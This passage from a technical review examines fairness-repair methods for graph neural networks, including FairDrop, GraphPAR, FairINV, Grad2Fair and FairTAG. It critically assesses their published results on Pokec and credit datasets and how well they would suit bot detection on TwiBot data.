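Dong and colleagues recommend FairWalk and CrossWalk when small group gaps are the main goal, and FairVGNN, EDITS, FairEdit or NIFTY when accurate predictions also matter. Both recommendations have drawbacks for bot detection. FairWalk and CrossWalk use only the links, so a detector built on them would ignore profiles and tweets. EDITS and FairEdit ran only on the three datasets without social links.

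The smallest gaps are also doubtful. FairWalk's gap on Pokec-z averaged 0.6 points over three runs, with a reported spread of 1.9. Gaps cannot be negative, and three non-negative numbers that average 0.6 cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.0. Perhaps the researchers averaged signed differences, so that runs favouring opposite regions cancelled out. The typical gap would then be larger than the table shows. CrossWalk's and EDITS's figures for German credit have the same problem.

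On German credit, every repair had a lower AUC than the ordinary GCN, and CrossWalk was hardly better than guessing. On Pokec-z, FairGNN and FairVGNN had a higher AUC than the GCN, and Dong and colleagues conclude that a repair need not reduce accuracy. But their GCN may have been poorly tuned, since an ordinary GCN has an AUC of 0.76 on Pokec-z in the FairINV paper, compared with 0.64 in the benchmark.

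The GNN fairness methods generally took longer to train than an ordinary GNN. EDITS was the slowest of those aimed at group gaps, because it optimises the whole graph. For bot detection, memory could be a greater obstacle than training time. Four of the five GNN fairness methods ran out of memory on the largest dataset, which has 129,726 researchers, and the bot-detection dataset TwiBot-22 has nearly eight times as many accounts.

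The remaining three methods aim at individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions and needs no group labels. One, InFoRM, adds up the differences between users' predictions, with more weight on pairs of similar users. On Pokec-z it cut this total from about 2.5 million to 900, while the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.61. Giving everyone the same prediction would cut the total to zero, so the total means little without the AUC.

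### FairDrop: removing links within groups

When most links join users from the same group, averaging over neighbours can make the group easier to recognise. Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, reduce this effect by removing links at random, with a bias against links within a group. FairDrop first marks each link with 1 if it joins two groups and 0 if it stays within one. It then flips each mark with probability ½ − δ, and finally keeps only the links marked 1. The chances of keeping a link are therefore

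$$P(\text{keep a mixed link}) = \tfrac12 + \delta, \qquad P(\text{keep a same-group link}) = \tfrac12 - \delta$$

The developer sets FairDrop's δ between 0 and ½. At 0, FairDrop removes half of the links regardless of group. At ½, it removes every same-group link and keeps every mixed one. It selects the links again in each round of training, which adds almost no computation.

The more a network is divided by group, the more links FairDrop has to discard to reach an even mix of same-group and mixed links. Suppose a network has 1,000 links, and 950 of them join users from the same region, the same share as in Pokec-z. With δ at 0.25, FairDrop keeps about 238 same-region links and 38 mixed links, so the same-region share falls only from 95% to 86%. An even mix requires a δ of 0.45, which leaves about 48 links of each kind, together less than a tenth of the original 1,000.

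That could reduce a bot detector's performance. About a quarter of the accounts in TwiBot-22 have exactly one neighbour. If that neighbour belongs to the same group, a δ of 0.25 would leave the account without neighbours in three-quarters of the training rounds.

Spinelli and colleagues designed FairDrop to predict missing links and to produce embeddings that reveal less about a user's group. They tested it on those two tasks, so their results do not show how it affects errors in labelling accounts.

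### GraphPAR: an adapter on a frozen graph model

A pretrained graph model learns from a network's links and user features without task labels, much as RoBERTa learns from text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked whether such models are biased in *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness* (2024), and developed GraphPAR to repair them. They tested DGI and GCA, which learn by comparing different views of a graph, and EdgePred, which learns to predict links. The table gives the gaps in percentage points before any repair.

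| Model | Pokec-z, demographic parity | Pokec-z, equal opportunity | Pokec-n, demographic parity | Pokec-n, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no pretraining | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| DGI | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| EdgePred | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| GCA | 7.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are less fair than an ordinary GCN, but their figures are mixed. The pretrained models had wider gaps in seven of the 12 comparisons, and most of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. On a dataset of credit-card holders, all three pretrained models had clearly narrower gaps than the GCN. The researchers trained and tested each model on the same network, so the experiment does not show whether a graph model carries bias from one network to another.

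GraphPAR leaves the pretrained model frozen and trains a small network, called an adapter, between it and the classifier. It starts by averaging the embeddings of each group and subtracting one average from the other. The result, $\alpha$, is a direction in the embedding that stands for the sensitive attribute, similar to the gender direction in SentDebias. For each user's embedding $h$, GraphPAR then creates altered copies

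$$h' = h + t\,\alpha, \qquad |t| \le \epsilon$$

where $t$ is a random number and $\epsilon$ limits how far a copy can move. If the group averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then $\alpha$ is (2, 0), and a user at (1.5, 2) gets copies between (0.5, 2) and (2.5, 2) when $\epsilon$ is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues trained the adapter in two ways. In the first, they trained it with the classifier to assign the user's correct label to every copy. In the second, MinMax, they penalised the largest distance between the adapter's output for the original embedding and its output for any copy. SentDebias subtracts the bias direction, whereas this adapter learns to be insensitive to movement along that direction while still doing its task.

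Both versions narrowed the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps for all three models on all three datasets, and accuracy never fell by more than about 1.5 points. With DGI on Pokec-z, for example, MinMax cut the demographic parity gap from 4.7 points to 1.6 and the equal opportunity gap from 3.0 to 0.5, while accuracy rose slightly. The consistency across models and datasets is better evidence than any single result, although the developers ran all the tests.

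GraphPAR can also prove, with high confidence, that a user's predicted label stays the same wherever the embedding moves along $\alpha$ within the limit. With MinMax, this guarantee covered 78% to 96% of users in the main tests. But it applies to changes in one user's embedding, so it does not limit the gap between real groups, which may also differ in other directions. A classifier that gave everyone the same label would meet the guarantee for every user.

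### Missing attributes and the cost of guessing them

FairDrop and GraphPAR require data on users' groups. The TwiBot datasets do not record traits such as gender or age, and most people do not disclose them. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 30% of users voluntarily disclosed such information.

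People who disclose a sensitive attribute may not be typical of their group. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information*, give the example of women who leave their gender out of applications for software engineering jobs because they fear discrimination. A model that learns to guess gender from the remaining applicants is trained on too few women and may guess badly for the people the fairness method is meant to protect.

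They also warn that when groups are guessed, a model can shrink the measured gap by changing the guesses. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 humans in group A and 50 of 1,000 in group B. If the part that guesses the groups moves 15 of the flagged people from B to A, the rates become 35 of 1,015 and 35 of 985. The measured gap falls from 3 percentage points to about 0.1, but the detector still flags the same 70 people.

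Guessing reduces users' privacy even when the guesses are right. A platform that infers every user's religion to check its bot detector creates a record that users never agreed to provide, and someone could steal it or use it for another purpose. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad2Fair* that the European Union's data protection law strictly protects data on racial origin, political opinions and religious beliefs.

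### FairINV: searching for groups that the model treats differently

FairINV trains without recorded attributes. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One Fits All*, first train an ordinary GNN. A second model then searches for a way to divide the users into two groups on which the first GNN performs as differently as possible. It repeats the search to find three such divisions. Finally, a new GNN learns to perform well and equally on the groups by minimising

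$$\text{Var}(L_1, L_2) + \alpha\,\text{Mean}(L_1, L_2)$$

for each division. Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the GNN's errors on the two groups, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of the average error.

Suppose one model has errors of 0.4 and 0.8 on two groups, and another has an error of 0.61 on both. With $\alpha$ at 1, the first scores 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.64 and the second scores 0.61, so training favors the equal model despite its higher average error. With $\alpha$ at 10, the value used for Pokec-z, the scores are 6.04 and 6.10, so training favors the unequal model.

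FairINV reduced the demographic parity gap between regions from 3.9 points to 2.7 on Pokec-z and from 2.8 to 1.2 on Pokec-n, with almost no loss in AUC. Training on Pokec-z took 210 seconds, compared with 302 for FairGNN and 963 for FairVGNN.

However, the groups that FairINV finds may not be the ones that matter to users. On Pokec-n, the gap between younger and older users stayed at 40 points, and among American defendants the gender gap rose slightly, from 11.5 to 12.1. A bot detector corrected with FairINV might become fairer between frequent and occasional users while its gap between languages stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues also included the sensitive attribute in the model's inputs, to match the competing methods, so these results do not show how well FairINV works when the attribute is missing altogether.

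### Grad2Fair: giving more weight to misclassified users

Grad2Fair, from July 2026, does not try to identify groups. It reports that when a GNN misclassifies users, the gradient, which measures how strongly the error responds to small changes in a user's features, can differ between groups. In artificial datasets, this difference grew with the bias built into them. On Pokec-z, though, the gradients of the two regions overlapped completely.

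The method therefore starts by making the bias worse. After a short period of normal training, the GNN learns only from the half of the users about whom it is most confident, which reinforces whatever shortcuts it has found. Grad2Fair then gives each user $u$ whom this GNN misclassifies the weight

$$w_u = 1 + \lambda\,\tilde k_u$$

and trains a new GNN with these weights. $\tilde k_u$ is the size of the user's gradient, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the repair. All other users keep a weight of 1. If $\lambda$ is 5 and $\tilde k_u$ is 0.6, an error on that user counts four times as much as usual.

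On the credit-card data, Grad2Fair reduced a GCN's demographic parity gap from 11.9 points to 4.7, though with a spread of 4.6 between runs. On Pokec-n, it reduced the gap from 2.8 points to 0.9, while accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.2%. Both results come from a version without the first stage, because the full method did worse on these datasets. Each round of training took about as long as it does for an ordinary GNN.

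Grad2Fair's weighting could amplify labeling errors in bot detection. If annotators mistook a person for a bot and the first GNN correctly classifies the account as human, Grad2Fair treats this as an error and gives the account more weight when training the new GNN to label it a bot. If annotators made such mistakes more often with one group, the weighting could widen that group's false-positive gap. Because the method and the usual measures rely on the same labels, the published gap might not reflect this increase.

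### Small gaps from labelling everyone alike

A classifier that gives everyone the same label has no gap of any kind between groups, and it can still have a high F1 score. If 70% of cases are positive and the classifier labels everyone positive, its precision is 0.7 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or about 82.4%.

FairINV's results on German credit are very close to what a model would get by labeling everyone positive. With a GCN, its F1 score was 82.36%, and its demographic parity gap was 0.48 points for age and 0.76 for gender. The original data's split of 700 good and 300 bad credit risks also fits this pattern, as does the fact that the gaps shrank for all four attributes the researchers checked.

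The F1 score alone does not show that a model gives every client the same label. GIN, an ordinary GNN of another type, scored 82.35% with a gap of 14.9 points, whereas a constant classifier would have no gap. FairINV's AUC of 0.69 does not rule out identical labels, because a model can rank clients fairly well and still place them all above the threshold for a positive label.

The spread between runs is better evidence of whether the models labelled nearly everyone positive. When Zhu and colleagues applied FairINV to GIN and to a third type, GraphSAGE, the equal opportunity gap for gender averaged 0.17 points over five runs, with a spread of 0.34. A spread twice the average means that four of the five runs had essentially no gap. In a dataset of 1,000 clients, that is unlikely unless the model found every positive case in both groups. If it did, its F1 scores of about 82.5% mean that it must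 have labelled nearly everyone positive. The GCN version probably didn't give every client the same label, since its equal opportunity figures for age imply that it missed some positive cases in at least three runs, but it may have come close. The share of clients labelled positive in each run would show how close each model came.

In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found clearer cases in the credit-card data, where several repaired GNNs had very high false-positive rates and FairSIN's was close to 100%. They report that their own method, which adjusts link weights, lowers the false-positive rate by 39% compared with the best existing repairs while narrowing the gaps about as much.

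A bot detector that labeled every account a bot would have no false-positive gap between groups, because it would wrongly flag every human in every group. If 14% of accounts were bots, as in TwiBot-22, a detector that labeled every account human would also have no gap, and it would be 86% accurate while finding no bots. A study of a repaired detector therefore needs to report the overall shares of bots found and humans wrongly flagged, alongside the gaps.

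### No tests on bot-detection data

None of these methods appears to have a published test on TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 or any other bot-detection benchmark. The closest evidence comes from predicting users' field of work on Pokec. The table compares the demographic parity gaps on Pokec-n, in percentage points, with and without each method. The last column gives the change in AUC, on a 0–100 scale, for the first three methods and the change in accuracy for the other two.

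| Method | Uses recorded groups to train | Gap without repair | Gap with repair | Change in AUC or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairVGNN | yes | 14.7 | 5.3 | +3.1 |
| NIFTY | yes | 14.7 | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| FairINV | no | 2.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| GraphPAR (DGI, MinMax) | yes | 3.6 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Grad2Fair | no | 2.8 | 0.9 | −1.4 |

The ordinary GCN had a gap of 14.7 points in the benchmark and 2.8 points in the FairINV and Grad2Fair papers. This 11.9-point difference is about as large as the biggest reduction in the table, so readers cannot use the table to rank the methods. It shows only that each method narrowed the gap under its own test conditions.

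GraphPAR has the most consistent results and could be the easiest to add to an existing detector, since it leaves the original model unchanged. It would still need group labels for enough users to calculate its direction. FairINV and Grad2Fair don't need these labels for training, but researchers would need some to check whether either method had worked. A sample of volunteers who report their own language, region or gender might be enough, and the platform would not have to guess anyone else's.

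## FairTAG, a language model and a graph neural network debiased together

Detectors such as BotRGCN pass text features from a language model to a graph neural network (GNN), so the GNN could amplify a bias in the language model. In *Fair Text-Attributed Graph Representation Learning*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured gaps between groups in such combined models and developed FairTAG to reduce them.

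The main FairTAG experiments predict whether a link exists between two users, as a social network does when it suggests friends, rather than labeling accounts. On Pokec, the groups are the two regions in each sample, and the main measure compares pairs of users from the same region with pairs from different regions. A smaller test labels the users.

### What the text features contain

Luo and colleagues hardly describe the text that represents a Pokec user. They say it contains "only personal information", so it probably consists of profile entries. If it names the user's region or home town, the language model can extract the group from it directly, and users from the same region will have similar embeddings for this trivial reason. The language of the text also matters, because Pokec is a Slovak network and the main encoder is a version of RoBERTa, which was trained on English.

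It is also unclear which simple features Luo and colleagues used for comparison. They cite node2vec, which, like DeepWalk, uses a user's position in the network and no text, but elsewhere they describe simple features as word counts or basic word embeddings. If they used node2vec, the experiment replaced information about links with information from profiles and did not compare two ways of encoding the same text.

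### Link gaps on Pokec-n

The table shows results on Pokec-n with a GCN, averaged over ten runs. GLEM alternates between training the language model and the GNN. SimTEG fine-tunes the language model to predict links, then passes its embeddings to the GNN. The demographic parity gap is the difference in average predicted link probability between same-region and mixed-region pairs. The equalised odds gap is based on the same difference, calculated separately for pairs with and without a real link. Both gaps are in percentage points, and AUC is on a 0–100 scale.

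| Features | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 81.2 | 58.1 | 28.5 |
| Plain language model | 82.5 | 60.9 | 30.1 |
| GLEM | 83.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |
| SimTEG | 83.9 | 62.1 | 29.9 |
| FairTAG | 84.9 | 47.5 | 18.7 |

The plain language model widened the demographic parity gap by 2.8 points and SimTEG widened it by 4.0, more than the reported spread between runs would explain. The equalised odds gap rose by less than 2 points, which could be chance.

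Demographic parity is a poor test of fairness here, because about 96% of the links in Pokec-n join users from the same region, compared with 59% of random pairs. Suppose a test contains 100 linked pairs and 100 random unlinked pairs. Of the 155 same-region pairs, 96 (62%) are linked, compared with 4 of the 45 mixed pairs (9%). A perfect predictor would therefore have a demographic parity gap of about 53 points. The GCN with simple features is only 5 points above that, and FairTAG is below it. The equalised odds gap is better evidence for FairTAG, because a perfect predictor would have none.

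Comparing only same-group and mixed pairs can also hide a difference between the two groups. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) gives the example of a network in which 50% of links are within one group, 30% are within the other and 20% are mixed. A model could suggest eight links within the first group, two mixed links and none within the second group, and still have the right share of mixed links.

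### A theorem about depth

Luo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why a language model would widen the gap. Users from the same group may describe themselves in similar words, so the language model gives them similar embeddings. Message passing could then make them even more alike with every layer. According to the theorem, if the language model reduces the average squared distance between members of the same group by $\delta$, then

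$$\Delta_{\text{LM}} \;\ge\; \Delta_0 + C\,\delta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_1^{2k}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{LM}}$ is the demographic parity gap with the language model's features, $\Delta_0$ is the gap with the original features, $K$ is the number of GNN layers and $C$ is a positive constant. $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that a layer uses to average neighbours, which is the most that one round of averaging can stretch the features. In a standard GCN $\lambda_1$ equals 1, so the sum equals the number of layers. Going from two layers to eight would quadruple the added term.

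The proof is weaker than the formula suggests. It leaves out a GCN's trained weights and nonlinear steps, an omission Luo and colleagues defend as a way to isolate the effect of averaging. It also assumes, rather than derives, that each layer adds its own term. The preceding calculation gives a single factor of $\lambda_1^{2K}$, which is 1 in a standard GCN for any number of layers.

The condition about distances is also too weak. In the proof, the predicted probability of a link depends on the dot product of two users' embeddings. If this score averages 2 for same-region pairs and 1 for mixed pairs, the link probabilities are about 88% and 73%, a gap of 15 points. Halving every embedding cuts the squared distance between same-region users to a quarter, which satisfies the theorem's condition, but it also cuts the scores to 0.5 and 0.25. The probabilities become 62% and 56%, so the gap shrinks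 to 6 points instead of growing.

Tests with deeper GCNs on Pokec-n support part of the theory. With the plain language model, the demographic parity gap rose from 60.9 points with two layers to 62.8 with four and 64.0 with eight. But it rose by similar amounts with GLEM, SimTEG and FairTAG, and Luo and colleagues did not run the deeper networks on simple features, so the rise may be unrelated to the language model. SimTEG places same-region users closer together than the plain language model does, so by the theorem's logic, the amount by which its gap exceeds the plain model's should grow with depth. That difference was 1.2 points with two layers, 1.1 with four and 1.4 with eight.

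### Distances within groups and between them

As evidence for the theorem's condition, Luo and colleagues measured the average squared distance between users in the same group. On Pokec-n it was 44.4 with simple features, 20.1 with the plain language model and 15.1 with SimTEG.

The paper does not report the distance between users in different regions (mixed pairs), so a change of scale could explain the whole drop. If embeddings are equally long on average in both regions, the difference in link scores depends on how much farther apart mixed pairs are than same-region pairs. Suppose that, with simple features, mixed pairs had an average squared distance of 50, which is 5.6 more than same-region pairs. If that distance fell in proportion to the same-region distance, to 22.6, the difference would shrink to 2.5. If it fell only to 30, the difference would grow to 9.9. Profiles that follow a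 common template might well have similar embeddings whatever the region, so the distance for mixed pairs probably fell too, but by an unknown amount.

Luo and colleagues ran the same tests on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, three networks of scientific papers linked by citations. The table shows how much the same-group distance changed from its value with simple features and how many points the demographic parity gap changed with a GCN.

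| Dataset | Distance, plain language model | Gap, plain language model | Distance, SimTEG | Gap, SimTEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −20.5% | +2.1 | −52.5% | +0.9 |
| CiteSeer | −15.6% | +0.2 | −35.5% | 0.0 |
| PubMed | −11.4% | −6.0 | −53.1% | −6.3 |
| Pokec-n | −54.7% | +2.8 | −66.0% | +4.0 |

The same-group distance fell in all eight comparisons, but the gap clearly widened in only a few. On PubMed, the plain language model lowered the gap from 46.1 points to 40.1, the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

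Luo and colleagues suggest that the details about methods in citation texts keep papers from clustering too tightly, whereas Pokec texts contain only personal details. Their measurements do not fit this explanation well. SimTEG reduced the same-group distance on PubMed by 53%, almost as much as the plain language model did on Pokec-n, yet the gap narrowed on PubMed and widened on Pokec-n.

The groups in the citation networks are categories of papers, not people, so results on PubMed are evidence about the theorem but not about discrimination. *FairProp* (2026), a later study of fairness in GNNs, splits the papers in these networks by whether their topic code is odd or even, and describes this grouping as a proxy.

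### Repeated figures in the Pokec-n results

Luo and colleagues also report two other gaps, based on link measures from Spinelli and colleagues. In *Drop Edges and Adapt* (2023), the group measure compares links that involve region A with links that involve region B, and counts a mixed link in both. The sub-group measure separates A–A, B–B and A–B links.

For Pokec-n with a GCN, the group and sub-group demographic parity gaps are identical, including the spreads between runs, for simple features (14.6), the plain language model (16.9) and GLEM (15.8). They should differ, because if the sub-group gap is the largest difference between any two kinds of link, it must exceed the group gap whenever there are mixed links and the group gap is not zero. It must also be at least as large as the gap between same-region and mixed pairs, which was 58.1 points with simple features. On Cora and CiteSeer,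 the sub-group gaps are larger than the group gaps, as expected. The sub-group column for Pokec-n is therefore probably a copying error, unless Luo and colleagues used an unusual definition that they do not state.

On Pokec-n with a GAT, all six of SimTEG's gaps are exactly 2.0 points lower than the plain language model's, and all six spreads are the same. Two methods with ten runs each would almost never produce this by chance, so at least one of the rows is probably wrong.

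The gap for simple features changes from 58.1 to 56.8 points when Luo and colleagues replace RoBERTa with T5. This is also odd, because no language model should be involved in producing those features. Perhaps they reran the GCN with different settings.

None of this proves that the main gaps in the GCN results are wrong, but it makes a difference of 3 or 4 points hard to trust. FairTAG's reduction is larger than that and appears in other results too. With T5 on Pokec-n, its gap was 45.9 points, compared with 59.9 for the plain language model. With RoBERTa on Pokec-z, its gap was 53.3 points, compared with 61.1.

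### Dropping easy examples

FairTAG retrains the language model before the GNN uses its features. It starts by fine-tuning a copy, called the oracle, to predict links from the texts of two users. Because most real links on Pokec join people from the same region, the oracle can do well by learning that shortcut. FairTAG then decides at random which training pairs to keep, with the probability

$$P(\text{keep } e) = q_e + \gamma\,(1-q_e)$$

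where $q_e$ is the oracle's error on pair $e$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the lowest possible chance of keeping a pair. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.3. A same-region link that the oracle predicts almost perfectly, with an error of 0.05, has a 34% chance of staying. A mixed link with an error of 0.7 has a 79% chance.

Unlike FairDrop, which selects links by group, this rule does not use the users' regions. It removes many same-region links because they tend to be easy, but it also removes easy pairs of unconnected users from different regions. A second language model trains on the pairs that remain. For the dropped pairs, it learns to match the oracle's predictions, so it retains what the oracle learned about them.

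### Preferring valid links between groups

The second stage concentrates on anchor users, who have real links both within their own region and outside it. For each anchor, FairTAG takes a mixed link $w$ and a same-region link $l$, and trains the model to raise the probability of $w$ relative to $l$. Without an extra safeguard term, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r_w - \log r_l]\big)$$

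Here $r_w$ is the model's current probability for the mixed link divided by its probability at the end of the first stage, and $r_l$ is the same ratio for the same-region link. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the mixed link's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the same-region link's stays at 0.6, $r_w$ becomes 1.5 and, with $\beta$ at 0.3, the loss falls to 0.634.

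The safeguard penalises the model if the mixed link becomes less likely than before. Without it, the model could satisfy the preference by lowering both probabilities, as long as the same-region link fell further. For pairs with no link, FairTAG trains the model to be more confident that two users from the same region are not connected.

Either stage alone achieved most of the reduction in the demographic parity gap on Pokec-n. The gap was 48.2 points with only the first stage, 48.9 with only the second and 47.5 with both. Combining the stages mattered more on CiteSeer, where the gap was 49.4 points with only the first, 51.5 with only the second and 42.7 with both.

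Luo and colleagues also tested FairTAG's language model without a GCN. On Pokec-n, removing the GCN narrowed the gap from 47.5 points to 43.5 and lowered the AUC from 84.9 to 82.9. The GCN thus made predictions more accurate but widened the gap, most of which was present without it. They did not report the same comparison for an ordinary language model, which would have shown more directly how much message passing amplifies that model's bias.

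FairTAG also compares well with debiasing methods that change only the GNN. On Pokec-n, FairDrop reduced the gap by about 1 point, to 57.0, and the two strongest competitors reduced it to about 50. G-FAME++, one of those two, had a smaller gap than FairTAG on CiteSeer.

A bot detector could adopt the first stage fairly simply, by dropping some of the accounts that an initial classifier labels easily. But, like Grad2Fair's weighting, this could give mislabelled accounts more influence on training. The second stage has no direct equivalent in bot detection, because a bot label belongs to one account and cannot connect two groups.

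### Labels for Pokec users

In the test closest to account classification, Luo and colleagues used a small neural network on top of the language model to predict a label for each Pokec user. They do not name the label, though studies of Pokec usually predict the field of work. They seem to have left out the GNN. The gaps between users from the two regions are in percentage points.

| Features | Pokec-n, accuracy | Pokec-n, demographic parity | Pokec-n, equalised odds | Pokec-z, accuracy | Pokec-z, demographic parity | Pokec-z, equalised odds |
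|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 68.6% | 3.8 | 2.9 | 66.8% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Plain language model | 69.0% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 67.3% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| SimTEG | 69.1% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 68.2% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| FairTAG | 69.5% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 69.9% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The plain language model barely changed the gaps. Its largest increase, 0.5 points on Pokec-z, is well within the spread between runs. SimTEG's equalised odds gap of 4.3 points on Pokec-z is the only sign that a language model made the labels noticeably less fair, and GLEM had a smaller gap there than simple features did. The wider link gaps on Pokec-n are therefore weak evidence that a language model would make account labels less fair.

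FairTAG narrowed the gaps even though it was trained on links rather than labels. Perhaps making the embeddings less dependent on region helped with both tasks. FairSIN, a debiasing method for GNNs, had even smaller gaps on Pokec-n, at 0.6 and 0.4 points, but was 1.6 points less accurate.

### Other tests of language models combined with GNNs

Before FairTAG, researchers had tested combinations of language models and graph neural networks (GNNs) mostly on problems other than fairness. Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs*, sorted the existing work into reliability, robustness, privacy and reasoning. In one robustness study they describe, features from large language models withstood tampering with links and texts better than simple features did. They found no work that applied large language models to fairness in GNNs, and suggested using these models to rewrite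 users' texts without sensitive information.

*Graph2text or Graph2token* (2025), another survey, suggests that well-designed prompts could make graph learning fairer without complex changes to the algorithm. The experiments on prompted models give this little support, since plain instructions hardly reduced gender bias. In *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, a survey by a different research group, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn that gendered words in a prompt, such as "waitress", could carry bias into a graph model. They call repairs that address the graph, the prompt and the language model together "largely underexplored". Work on other risks has continued, for example in *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

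*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* includes the closest test from 2026 that labels users, which covers banned crowdworkers. All eight models received text features from the same encoder, Sentence-BERT, so differences between them come from the graph models and their training. The test cannot measure how much bias the encoder contributed, because no model used a different encoder or simple features.

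The four models that best separated banned users from others, with AUCs of about 75 to 80, had equal opportunity gaps between education groups of 9.2 to 13.3 points. The four weaker models, with AUCs of 69 to 72, had gaps of 1.9 to 3.5 points. The weaker models may have been fairer, or they may have flagged too few users for a large gap to appear. The study does not report the share of users each model flagged. For all eight models, AUC differed between the education groups by 7.8 to 14.1 points, so even the models with small equal opportunity gaps were noticeably worse at ranking users in one group than in the other.
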